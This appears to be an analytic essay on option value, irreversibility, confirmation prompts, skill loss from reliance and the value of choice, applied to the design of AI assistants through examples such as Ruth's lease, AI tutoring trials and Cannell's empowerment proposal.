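Ruth gains from waiting because the lease binds her. If she could leave for free, she should sign today and move out if the nightclub comes, which would give her 10 or 0, an average of 5. If leaving had a cost, waiting would be better only when that cost was more than 4. So a step can be worth delaying even if reversing it is expensive rather than impossible.

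For the fee to be worth paying, Ruth also has to expect news that could change her mind. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) proves, for a model of resource use, that better information favours flexibility only if some of the possible news would be good and some bad. If the nightclub would reduce the flat's value from 10 to 2, Ruth would sign either way and the fee would be wasted. The news can also be about what Ruth will like, which she may not yet know.

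Finally, she must be able to act on what she learns. Suppose the landlord takes the fee but keeps showing the flat, and there is a 50% chance that someone else rents it first. Waiting is then worth only 0.5, so she should sign today.

### When waiting is a mistake

An irreversible action can still be worth taking. Arrow and Fisher, quoted by Fisher and Hanemann, say that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, which are then "balanced against costs in the usual way". In Ruth's case, waiting is the worse choice if the fee is above 4, no matter how permanent the lease is.

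Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann accept this objection, which they credit to Freeman and to Miller and Lad. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill to find out how much there is. In such cases the prospect of learning strengthens the case for *some* development. How much development is justified depends on how quickly the information comes. If one well reveals nearly everything, the company should drill one well and stop. Fisher and Hanemann think such cases are less common in conservation, where biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting it down. Such cases may be more common in personal decisions. Ruth might have to make the new commute to find out whether she can bear it, and an assistant could help by finding her a room for a month so she can try it.

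Waiting can also have irreversible effects. If Ruth's assistant had kept waiting for more information about the job until after the employer's deadline, the offer would have lapsed. The OECD discusses the same problem in climate policy. A government that postpones cutting emissions until the science improves avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet may warm irreversibly in the meantime. An assistant that treats doing nothing as the safe choice would count only the losses from acting.

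Evidence on how much waiting is worth in practice is sparse and mixed. The OECD cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty justified extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. It also cites a 2008 survey in which Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. People implicitly wanted compensation for committing now instead of deciding a year later with more information, and the amount was over 75% of what they would pay on average for the cleanup.

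### Better information doesn't always favour flexibility

For a yes-or-no choice like Ruth's, better information that will arrive whether or not she waits can only strengthen the case for waiting. This need not hold when people choose *how much* to commit. Epstein (1980) compared decisions that begin with the same uncertainty and differ only in how much the person learns before a second decision. In one example, a firm buys machinery now and hires workers later, and the prospect of learning more before hiring can lead it to buy either more or less machinery.

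Suppose K units of machinery and L workers produce K^(1/4) × L^(1/2) units of output, each of which will sell for 1 or 3 with equal probability. If the firm hires the most profitable number of workers, its earnings before paying for machinery are proportional to the square of the price it expects when hiring. If it learns the price before hiring, that square will be 1 or 9, with an average of 5. If it has to hire first, it expects a price of 2, and the square is 4. The most profitable amount of machinery is proportional to the square of these averages, 5 and 4, so a firm that will learn the price before hiring buys 25/16 as much machinery as one that has to hire first, or 56% more. It buys more because it can hire many workers when the price is high, and the extra machinery makes them more productive.

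Economists disagree about how much this weakens the case for flexibility. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the usual result still holds in the machinery case if flexibility is better defined, and that the true exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that the result holds whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. The result fails for people who are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

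The machinery example gives an assistant a reason not to refuse all irreversible spending. Ruth can't get the landlord's fee back either, but paying it makes the council's decision useful to her.

### Which options are worth keeping

All of these calculations need figures like the 10 and the −8. If the nightclub would make the flat worth −1 instead, Ruth should sign today, since signing would be worth 4.5 on average and waiting 3. A hedonist might choose the figure by estimating how much sleep she would lose, and a desire theorist by asking how much she wants quiet. An assistant's designers therefore still have to decide what is good for her when they use the argument for waiting.

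An option adds to the value of waiting only if some possible news would lead Ruth to choose it, and it adds more the likelier that news is and the better the option would then be. Suppose the landlord also offers to hold 30 windowless basements, none of which Ruth would rent whatever the council decided. With the two flats, she would have 32 outcomes to choose from, and her score would rise from 1 bit to 5, but the value of waiting would stay the same.

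Part of the argument holds without figures. Graham-Tomasi calls one choice more options-preserving than another if it leaves open everything the other does. Waiting until Friday leaves Ruth free to sign or not, whereas signing now leaves her only the lease. If the landlord held the flat for free, waiting would be at least as good as signing now, whatever she values, as long as she chose by those same values on Friday. But this ranking can't compare sets of options when neither contains the other, such as the channels on her remote control and the countries her passport lets her enter, and it can't show whether waiting is worth a fee.

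### Asking before acting

An assistant may be unable to undo sending an email, deleting a folder, buying a ticket or signing a contract. Often it can make the step reversible, for example by holding the email for a minute or moving the folder to a recycle bin. Otherwise it can ask for confirmation, and during that short wait the user may notice a mistaken command.

Heitzig and Potham calculate how often it should ask. A person wants the assistant to do either A or B, and each time they give a command there is a probability ε that they give the wrong one. The assistant promises to act once it has received k matching commands in a round. If the commands in a round don't all match, it starts again. The person's capability for the goal they have is then

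$$C(k)=\frac{\gamma^k(1-\varepsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^k-\varepsilon^k\right]}$$

where γ is the discount factor for each command. With an error rate of 10% and γ at 0.99, the best number is two, meaning one command and one confirmation:

| Matching commands required | Chance of the right action in the end | Average number of commands | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.0 | 0.891 |
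| 2 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 4.1 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 99.98% | 6.1 | 0.941 |

Extra requests for confirmation backfire because people also make mistakes when they confirm. Going from two commands to three prevents few wrong actions, but it raises the chance of having to start again from 18% to 27% per round, and each round takes longer. For the same reason, a higher error rate doesn't always call for more questions. With γ still at 0.99, the formula's best number of commands is one at a 1% error rate, two at 10% and three at 30%, but two again at 48%, when the answers are almost random. If urgency lowers γ to 0.9, an assistant facing a 10% error rate shouldn't ask for confirmation.

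The formula assumes that each answer is an independent attempt to say what the person wants. But someone who clicks "yes" out of habit repeats the original mistake, so asking takes time without catching the error. In that case, requiring two commands would lower the person's capability from 0.891 to 0.882. An assistant would do better to state the consequence ("this deletes 4,000 photos") than to ask "are you sure?" again.

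A second reason for Heitzig and Potham's assistant to delay an irreversible step is that the person keeps the power to decide for longer. This reason remains even when nobody has anything left to learn, so it isn't quasi-option value. It could lead an assistant to keep asking questions when the person's wishes are already clear. The calculation excludes this reason because the assistant is assumed to care only about the person's current power.

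The formula treats every mistake alike, so it gives the same number of confirmations for sending a birthday card as for deleting a thesis. Suppose instead that a wrong action is as bad as having to give some number of extra commands. Requiring a third command reduces the chance of a wrong action by about 1.1 percentage points and adds 1.7 commands on average. If a mistake is as bad as 100 extra commands, the third isn't worth requiring. If it is as bad as 1,000, the third is worth requiring but a fourth isn't.

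## Preserving the options of a person's future self

An assistant can ask a user to confirm a step before taking it, but parents make many lasting decisions for children who are too young to answer. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have rights that protect the choices of the adults they will become.

Joel Feinberg used the term *rights-in-trust* for rights that a child can't exercise yet but that others can already violate. Adults have a right to practise a religion or walk down the street. A two-month-old can't do either, but cutting off the baby's legs would violate the right to walk long before the child could use it. Others therefore have to keep such options open until the child is old enough to choose among them.

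The usual test case is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14, and train them for farm life. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child’s Right to an Open Future*, treats the ruling as denying a 15-year-old girl, Barbara, the right to decide on her own education. That complaint concerns what Barbara wanted at 15, whereas a right-in-trust protects her as an adult who might, at 30, want to be a doctor and find that she left school too early.

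### How open a future has to be

Feinberg's essay supports two readings. In one passage, he wants children to reach adulthood with "as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible." In another, he objects only to closing "certain key options." *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) calls the first reading strong and the second moderate. On the moderate reading, a child is entitled to a reasonable range of skills and opportunities.

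The strong reading is close to an instruction to maximize reachable outcomes. Millum argues that if it requires parents or the state to provide options, it would bankrupt them, since the right to free speech alone would require providing the means to publish a newspaper and broadcast on television. If it only forbids parents to remove options, it still rules out ordinary decisions. Millum imagines Graeme, who turns down a free baptism for his baby daughter from a sect that admits only people baptized as infants, and Shamina, who takes a better job in another city, where her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. Both parents close off options without seeming to wrong their child.

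Claudia Mills, in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003), objects that every upbringing closes some futures, and that a child who pursues one activity in depth has less time for others. Suppose a girl has 5,000 free hours before she turns 18. If she spends 500 hours on each of ten activities, she can take up any of them as a hobby. If she spends all 5,000 on the violin, she may be able to join an orchestra, which is very unlikely after the first upbringing. Counting the outcomes open to her would still rank the first upbringing higher, because it leaves her ten possible hobbies.

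The moderate reading survives this objection. Lotz (2006) holds in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* that parents owe a child a range of "feasible and valuable options" and the ability to think critically about them. Either the violin or the ten hobbies could meet this standard, provided the girl also gets a decent general education.

Millum's own objection is harder to answer. Under the strong reading, parents can at least list the choices that adults' rights protect and keep all of them open. Once parents may close some options, they need a way to decide which ones, and Feinberg doesn't supply it. They have to rely on something else, such as the child's interests, and the right then adds nothing. *No right to an open future* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from cases about genetic testing and selection for disability. A defender can reply that the phrase "right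 to an open future" reminds parents of interests their child doesn't have yet. That is a reasonable use for the phrase, but it doesn't help them decide whether two more years of school matter more than a family's religion. The designers of an option-preserving assistant also need a way to decide which outcomes to count.

Keeping as many options open as possible may also favour one way of life over others. The Amish parents believed that high school taught competitiveness and worldly success, which their faith rejects. Some ways of life, like that of the sect in Graeme's county, are open only to people who enter them as children. A childhood spent sampling alternatives suits a liberal society, where people choose their own way of life, but it prepares children poorly for a community that expects them to stay.

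One reply is that the two kinds of closure aren't equally severe. An adult with a full education can still take up farming, while one who left school at 14 will struggle to become a doctor. Another reply appeals to authenticity instead of autonomy. Parents who place no value on free choice may still want their son to stay in the faith because he believes in it, not because he never learned enough to earn a living elsewhere. Both replies justify enough education to make leaving possible, which is much less than the strong reading requires.

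### Why adults are different

Millum uses an example to show that respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what they decide *now*. Bailu wants to borrow Amitabh's pen. Amitabh refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow, but he says yes today, so Bailu may borrow it.

Millum is criticizing Feinberg's step from an adult's future rights to duties towards the child, but the example also shows why an assistant can't act as trustee for Ruth at 50. Ruth is already an autonomous adult, so she may sign a two-year lease or spend five years training as a lawyer, knowing that she will have fewer options later. An assistant that refused to help, for the sake of her future self, would override a right she has now.

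The case for protecting an adult's options therefore has to rest on both her consent and whether she would endorse the result later, since neither is enough alone. Ruth might agree to something without foreseeing what it will do to her. The assistant might also cause her later endorsement, as Alice's assistant did when it made her content to eat badly.

### Losing a skill to an assistant

An assistant can narrow a person's options without taking any irreversible step. If it writes all of Ruth's reports, she has her evenings free, but she may slowly get worse at writing them. She could then do more than before with the assistant but less without it.

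Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how often she will have to manage alone. Let C₁ be her chance of doing a task well with the assistant, C₀ her chance without it once she has come to rely on it, and q the share of occasions when she doesn't have it. Her overall chance is

$$C=(1-q)\,C_1+q\,C_0$$

Suppose that Ruth would succeed 80% of the time if she had never used the assistant. With it she succeeds 95% of the time, but when she has to work alone she is out of practice and succeeds only 50% of the time. Relying on the assistant then improves her overall chance of success as long as she has to work without it less than a third of the time. If she lacks it on one day in fifty, her chance rises from 80% to about 94%. If she were a student whose only test was an exam without AI, her chance would fall from 80% to 50%.

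These figures are invented, and the formula treats all failures alike. A surgeon whose software fails during an operation may need the old skill more that day than on the other forty-nine. People who can no longer do a task may miss the assistant's mistakes, which lowers C₁ as well. Heitzig and Potham's precaution against dependence would give an assistant some reason to keep C₀ high.

### Trials with students

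*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Maryland trial with 30 instructors and 2,379 students, in which half the instructors were chosen at random to add an AI tutor to their courses. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor appeared to lower final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 36th. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. Across all courses, the estimated drop in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, with less statistical certainty.

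But only about 15% of the students with access used the tutor even once. Bartanen (2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*) argues that a tool so few people used is unlikely to have had such a large effect. If it affected only its users, each would have had to lose about 1.9 standard deviations to lower the overall average by 0.29. Perhaps the tutor changed how instructors taught, or the two groups of 15 instructors differed by chance. The university has held off on a wider release, and its provost told Palmer (2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*) that the study had produced no clear findings.

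The record of students' requests is more useful. Liu and colleagues classified about 74% of requests as asking for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% as asking for feedback on the student's own work. The tutor had a mode that guided students towards an answer instead of giving it, but only two instructors were using that mode at the end of the term.

By contrast, classes that used AI did better in maths in a Google trial in Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes, half of which used the AI model Gemini in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers introduced each topic, pairs of pupils worked on it with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (plausible range 0.03 to 0.49) relative to the other classes, enough to take a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Ghahramani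 (2026) stresses in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2%.

The other classes kept their usual lessons, so the gain may have come as much from the pair work and discussion as from the AI. The gain was also uneven, and Google's estimates imply that it was only about 0.06 for a pupil who started one standard deviation below average.

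An assistant does not always protect people's abilities by withholding answers, though these two trials might suggest it does. Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam. Students who could use it throughout scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than students who first had to read on their own. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, let undergraduates use ordinary AI tools to learn an unfamiliar topic and then tested them without AI. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than students who had learned without the tools, and the advantage remained a week later. The quality of their essays changed little, so they may have gained more in knowledge than in the ability to build an argument.

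*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations on assessments designed to rule out AI help, typically supervised exams on paper. However, Liu and colleagues cite work by Bastani and colleagues (2025) and Strömberg and colleagues (2026) in which students did better with general-purpose AI and then worse without it, though tutoring safeguards may reduce the loss. An AI tutor can also make little difference because students ignore it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that the typical pupil messaged the AI tutor Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and that pupils' gains were similar to those from the same practice software without AI.

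AI help can leave students better able to work alone, but not reliably. These trials tested people who were learning something new, so they don't show how quickly Ruth would lose a skill she has had for ten years.

### What developers say about reliance

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, treats a person's reliance on Claude as acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in how to write it. The case is different if they have said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude isn't in their interest.

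OpenAI puts more weight on instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI's models should follow a chain of command made up of the company's own rules and the instructions of developers and users. One reason given is respect for "human autonomy and intellectual freedom", and OpenAI doesn't want models to pursue benefiting humanity as a goal of their own. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against encouraging emotional reliance on the assistant, but a person can lose a skill without being emotionally attached to the assistant.

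A statistics student might ask an assistant for full solutions to a practice sheet five weeks before an exam in which she can't use AI. On reflection, she might endorse having this one sheet done for her but regret having all five done. An assistant that sees only this request can't tell whether she will hand over the other sheets too. To apply Anthropic's standard, it has to guess what she wants from the course, which is the kind of guess that option preservation was meant to avoid. Asking whether she has an exam would help more than refusing. If she is about to drop statistics, there is little reason to protect her skill in it.

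Under OpenAI's approach, Leila gets the solutions unless the university has set up the assistant to guide her instead. This respects her decision and gives the university a way to support learning. But most of the Maryland instructors left their tutor set to give direct answers, so such a rule protects students only if someone chooses the setting with care.

Suppose that Ruth, settled in her new job, wants an assistant to write her weekly sales report. She has written hundreds and would rather spend the time phoning her father. Both companies' standards favour writing it for her. A lesson in report writing would waste her evening, and insisting on one would be patronising.

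If she is later promoted and has to check other people's reports, she will need to spot wrong figures quickly. She may have lost that ability without noticing, because the assistant always wrote her reports. The assistant could tell her about this risk at the start and suggest that she write one report in ten herself. If she declines, it should write all ten.

Asking a user again a year later whether she approves of relying on the assistant is worthwhile, but her answer is less informative than it seems. By then, working alone would take her longer, so she has more reason to approve than she had when she could do the job easily either way. Her first answer may be better evidence of what is good for her, but if the two conflict, the assistant has to follow her current one.

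## Why having a choice might be worth something

Ruth can let an assistant write her sales reports and lose little that she cares about. She would probably not let it choose where she lives or what to give her father for his birthday, even if it chose well. People have several reasons for wanting a choice, only some of which are also reasons for wanting more options.

### Getting what suits one

The simplest reason to value choice is that people who choose for themselves tend to get what they like. This is the *instrumental* value of choice. Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, gives the example of ordering at a restaurant. He wants food that suits his tastes, and he is more likely to get it if he chooses the dish himself.

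Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave the idea a mathematical form. A menu here is any set of items from which a person will later pick one. Someone who knows exactly what they will want should value a menu at the worth of its best item, so combining two menus could never beat the better of the two. Kreps studied people who sometimes prefer the combined menu to both, which makes sense if they are unsure what they will want. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, writes the value of a menu A in Kreps's theory as

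$$V(A)=\sum_{s}\mu(s)\,\max_{x\in A}u_s(x)$$

where μ(s) is the probability that the person will turn out to have taste s, and u_s(x) is what item x is worth to someone with that taste.

Suppose that on Monday, Ruth's assistant can hold tickets for things she might do on Saturday. She has a 60% chance of feeling lively then and a 40% chance of feeling tired.

| Item | Worth if lively | Worth if tired | Average |
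|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Film | 4 | 7 | 5.2 |
| Lecture | 3 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Dinner | 8 | 6 | 7.2 |

With only the concert ticket, she can expect 6.8. With both the concert and the film available, she can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8, because she can decide on the night. The arithmetic is the same as for waiting for news, except that what she learns is her own mood.

Adding the lecture leaves the menu's value at 8.8, because Ruth prefers the film in either mood and would never choose the lecture. Economists call such an item *dominated*. Adding the dinner doesn't raise the value either, even though it is the best single thing to book, because Ruth prefers the concert when she is lively and the film when she is tired. An assistant that rated items one at a time would put the dinner at the top of its list, although Ruth has no use for it once she has tickets to the concert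 and the film.

Ruth's choice of menu doesn't fully reveal her reasons. She may want the film ticket because she expects to be tired, or because she thinks tiredness is unlikely but would make her hate the concert. Sadowski points out that models like Kreps's can't separate these reasons. The difference matters once the assistant learns that she slept badly on Friday, and Sadowski proposes observing how her preferences between menus change with such information. People can also misjudge their future tastes. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver compare the menus a person wants with what that person later picks, and describe someone who completely overlooks a taste they later have. If Ruth never imagines being tired, she will see no point in the film ticket until Saturday.

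The formula assumes that she picks the better item on the night. If she always picked the worse one, she would average only 3.2. An assistant that ignored her mood and booked the concert would get her an average of 6.8, so choosing for herself is better only if she picks correctly more than about 64% of the time (assuming she errs equally often in either mood). If the assistant could read her mood correctly 90% of the time, it would average 8.24, and she would have to be right more than 90% of the time to do better. Scanlon similarly says that choosing his own dish at a restaurant is a worse way to get a good meal if he is drunk or knows nothing about the cuisine, and that the value of choosing depends on how well someone else would order for him. The instrumental case for letting people decide therefore weakens as assistants get better at predicting what they like.

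Having a choice is still worth something, partly because people learn from choosing. Cote (2021) argues in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* that options have *diagnostic* value, meaning that they give people self-knowledge that makes them better judges of what to want. If an assistant plans every Saturday for a user, she may enjoy them all and still not know what she likes.

### What a choice shows

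Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would be more likely to get something she liked if she chose it. The present means more coming from him because it reflects how he feels about her, what he remembers of her tastes and how much trouble he took. Scanlon calls this *demonstrative* value, which is separate from the instrumental value of getting her a present she likes. He also wants to furnish his own apartment and write his own lectures, though a decorator or a talented graduate student might do them better, and he feels even more strongly about choosing his career and how he lives.

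Demonstrative value can also count against having a choice. If a friend and a stranger were competing for a job, Scanlon might prefer that someone else decide, so that the result need not reflect how he weighs merit against loyalty. Many other choices, such as which brand of bin bags to buy, have little or no demonstrative value for most people.

Choice has *symbolic* value when people normally make a certain kind of decision for themselves unless they are incompetent, because taking the decision away from someone then implies that they are below standard. Suppose a waiter asks Ruth what her father would like while he is sitting beside her. She answers correctly, so her father gets the meal he would have ordered, and choosing soup himself would have expressed very little about him anyway. He still has good reason to be annoyed. For a similar reason, Scanlon might order for himself in front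 of sophisticated friends, even though they would order better.

This value depends on how other people are treated, so a restriction that covers everyone may take away little of it. A bank's assistant would insult customers over 75 if it asked only them to confirm large payments, but asking every customer would just slow them down. Scanlon thinks a law that restricts people for their own good is easiest to justify when a bad choice would have serious consequences for them, they tend to choose badly in those circumstances, choosing expresses little, and this tendency is so common that the law singles nobody out. People still disagree about particular cases. Scanlon considers the freedom to drive without a seat belt trivial, while others resent even a warning buzzer.

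### Paying to keep a decision

Choice may also have *intrinsic* value, meaning that it is good for its own sake. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson, 2019) discusses a case from the economist Amartya Sen. Two people are starving. One has no food, while the other could eat but is fasting for religious reasons. Sen thinks the second is better off overall. But fasting expresses devotion only because the person could eat, so demonstrative value could explain the difference instead.

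Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people would give up to keep the right to make a decision. Participants worked in pairs. One, the principal, had the right to choose between two projects and decide how much effort to put in. More effort cost more and raised the chance of success. The principal could keep this right or pass it to the other participant, the agent, who might favour the other project. Before learning the agent's effort, the principal named the lowest effort at which they would hand over this right. If the agent's effort reached that level, the agent's decisions took effect; otherwise, the principal's did.

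Each principal's answer identifies two gambles that they treat as equally good, the one they would run themselves and the one the agent would run at the minimum effort. Later, the principals put a cash price on each gamble as a plain lottery, with no decision attached. On average, they priced the agent's gamble about 17% higher, whereas the two prices should match if deciding had no value of its own. Someone whose own gamble was worth 60 would have handed over the decision only for a gamble worth about 70.

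Ordinary dislike of risk doesn't explain the gap, because the same person priced both gambles. An illusion of control might explain it, since people can feel that a gamble is more likely to pay off when they run it themselves. Participants knew the chance of success for each level of effort, which makes that illusion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Some may also have overstated the minimum they would accept, as if bargaining, though the rules gave them no reason to.

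The experiment also can't separate wanting to choose from not wanting a stranger to choose. If the second motive accounts for most of the 17%, people might pay a different amount to keep a computer from deciding for them. Even a perfect measurement would show only that people want to decide, not that deciding is good in itself.

Gustafsson argues that freedom of choice isn't intrinsically valuable, because assuming that it is leads to a contradiction. Suppose Ruth can buy insurance or go without, and a reasonable person could prefer either. If freedom of choice is intrinsically valuable, she has better freedom of choice with both options than if she had to go without. Now the insurer also offers her free insurance, which any reasonable person would prefer to the other two options. Adding an option shouldn't make her freedom of choice worse, so three options are at least as good as two. But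 she no longer has any reason to buy insurance or go without, so the three options offer no better freedom of choice than free insurance alone. It follows that having to take free insurance gives her better freedom of choice than having to go without. This is a contradiction, because neither situation gives her any choice.

Someone who believes that choice has intrinsic value has to reject one of these steps. The most promising one to reject is the assumption that an extra option never makes freedom of choice worse. The free offer turned Ruth's real decision into an obvious one. She is better off, but someone who values deciding could accept that she has lost something. On that view, an assistant that found Ruth one outstanding job would improve her prospects but reduce the intrinsic value of her choice.

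### Freedom with no particular use in mind

The political philosopher Ian Carter argues that freedom has *non-specific* value, meaning value apart from the particular things a person is free to do. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021), he says this is why it makes sense to care how much freedom people have overall, and not only which particular things they are free to do. The philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka consider talk of overall freedom redundant, because they think the value of particular freedoms already covers everything that matters. Carter replies that they considered only measures that give more weight to more valuable options.

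Carter's clearest case, which comes from Isaiah Berlin, is a prisoner who is overjoyed at a sudden release, even if they have nothing in mind to do. According to Cote, Carter also argues that it is useful to have freedom in reserve because people's aims change and they can't foresee all of them. Similarly, people want more money without knowing what they will buy.

The comparison with money helps Carter's critics. Money is useful only for what it can buy, so perhaps non-specific value is just instrumental value for people who don't know what they will want. Kreps's formula already covers that kind of ignorance. It can apply even to the prisoner, who has no list of possible future tastes, because Kreps later reinterpreted the model to cover *unforeseen contingencies*. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini note this reinterpretation in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*,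 which extends the model. Nehring (1999) likewise traces the wish for flexibility to people's expectation that something they haven't thought of will change what they want. The prisoner's joy fits this account well.

Carter accepts that non-specific value needn't be intrinsic, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. But an option that a person would not choose under any circumstances is worth nothing in Kreps's model, while Carter holds that it still adds to the person's freedom, and that freedom is valuable as such.

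Examples from Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, favour the instrumental reading. Someone who is sure that a blue car is the best way to travel could be wrong, and an alternative insures them against the mistake. A train is better insurance than a red car. And hardly anyone would care whether they could take one can of Coke from a fridge with 50 identical cans or from one with 500. If sheer quantity of freedom mattered much, the other 450 cans ought to matter more than they do. (Garnett still argues that a government that wants to be neutral should give some weight to the number of options.)

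Carter's argument from autonomy is harder to reduce to usefulness. To live a life of her own making, Ruth must be able to say no to some things and yes to others, so freedom is part of such a life as well as a means to it. But according to the philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Cote cites for a similar view, autonomy requires only an *adequate* range of options. The argument therefore supports giving Ruth enough options, but it doesn't show that she gains from each further one.

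### Adding options or leaving the decision alone

An assistant can serve the instrumental value of choice by finding options that might suit Ruth best or, if it predicts her well enough, by giving her the outcome without the options. The non-specific value of choice gives it a reason to add options even when it can't say what she would use them for, especially options unlike the ones she has.

Demonstrative, symbolic and intrinsic value depend on who decides. Suppose the assistant finds twelve good presents for Ruth's father. If Ruth picks one, the present reflects her judgement, though less of her memory and effort than if she had thought of it herself. If the assistant picks one and sends it, the number of presents it considered doesn't affect these values.

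Goal-based power doesn't measure whether a person makes her own decisions. An assistant could watch what Ruth browses, work out what she wants and order it before she has made up her mind. She would be likely to attain whichever goal she had, so her measured power would be high even though she had decided almost nothing. An assistant that maximized this measure would need a separate rule for when to leave a decision to her.

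If Ruth were like the average participant in the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, the assistant's choice would have to be worth about a sixth more than her own before she should want it to take over. That figure comes from laboratory gambles. It is probably too low for choosing a flat and too high for choosing bin bags.

Scanlon observes that people usually rely on rough standards of this kind in moral argument. They treat choosing whom one lives with as very important for everyone, although some people care less about it than others. An assistant could start with the same standards and let its user change them, because people also value choosing *whether* to choose. If Ruth tells the assistant to buy her groceries without asking her, and can take the decision back when she likes, the assistant doesn't imply that she is incompetent by buying them. She can also tell it to choose her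 father's present, but then the present will no longer show what she thought he would like.

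## Whether counting reachable outcomes is neutral among theories of well-being

A company whose users disagree about the good life might hope that they could at least agree on wanting options. Its argument would go like this:

1. On every theory of well-being, whatever is good for a person is some outcome.
2. A person who can reach more outcomes can reach more of the candidates for what is good.
3. So it is better for a person to be able to reach more outcomes, whichever theory is true.

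The claim that counting reachable outcomes is neutral among theories of well-being is partly right. If an assistant adds one outcome to those a user can reach and takes none away, she is no worse off on any of these theories, as long as she chooses well and the addition doesn't change the value of the other outcomes.

But most of what an assistant does opens some outcomes and closes others, or spends money that could have opened others. Neither set of reachable outcomes then contains the other, so the assistant has to compare their sizes, and the larger set may lack the one thing that is good for her. To reach the conclusion, the company also has to assume that larger sets tend to contain better outcomes. Whether they do depends on how it counts and weights outcomes.

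The first premise also needs care. Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as a set of states of the world. A hedonist can accept that only if the description of a state includes how Ruth feels in it, not just her job, address and bank balance. Other goods, such as keeping a promise for thirty years, are histories and can't be captured by describing the final year alone. A designer can add feelings and history to the description, but doing so requires a judgment about what might be good for people.

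### Cannell's case for empowerment

Jacob Cannell's forum essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) makes a bold version of the argument. Cannell argues that people who want very different things in the distant future mostly need the same things first, such as health, money, knowledge and influence, which AI researchers call *instrumental convergence*. The further ahead one looks, he argues, the more alike the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals become, so an AI can help with the steps those plans share without knowing people's final goals. He concludes that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us".

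Steven Byrnes, replying below Cannell's essay, split the thesis into three claims: that an advanced AI would have a reliable concept of empowerment, that training could make it pursue that concept, and that the result would be good. He had doubts about all three. On the concept, he said he had no idea how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. On the result, he agreed with another commenter, Charlie Steiner, that such an AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. It would also prefer people who *wanted* to live that way.

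Cannell accepted that a long-term view favours saving over spending. He suggested that the AI could discount the future about as steeply as people do, or use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. He also thought that an AI much more capable than people would find it easier to earn money for them than to brainwash them into earning it.

These replies make the proposal more sensible but less neutral. Suppose Ruth has £5,000 and a holiday would cost all of it. If the horizon moves forward with the calendar, the assistant would oppose the holiday every year. An assistant that maximized her power on her 60th birthday would have no reason to oppose the holiday after that date, but it would still oppose it when she was 59. Using learned values for the short term would solve this, but the assistant would then have to work out what people want, which is the task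 that empowerment was supposed to replace.

Cannell and Byrnes disagree most about the values that don't lead back to empowerment. Cannell thinks these values are the most likely to drift as people change, so locking them in could be disastrous. Byrnes replied that the same values determine what the future will be like, and that people want to have fun as an end in itself. Byrnes has the stronger argument on this point. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists can all agree that money is useful, but none of them thinks that dying with a lot of it makes a life go well.

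### Trains and cars

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. They started from three axioms:

- Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, since neither gives a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

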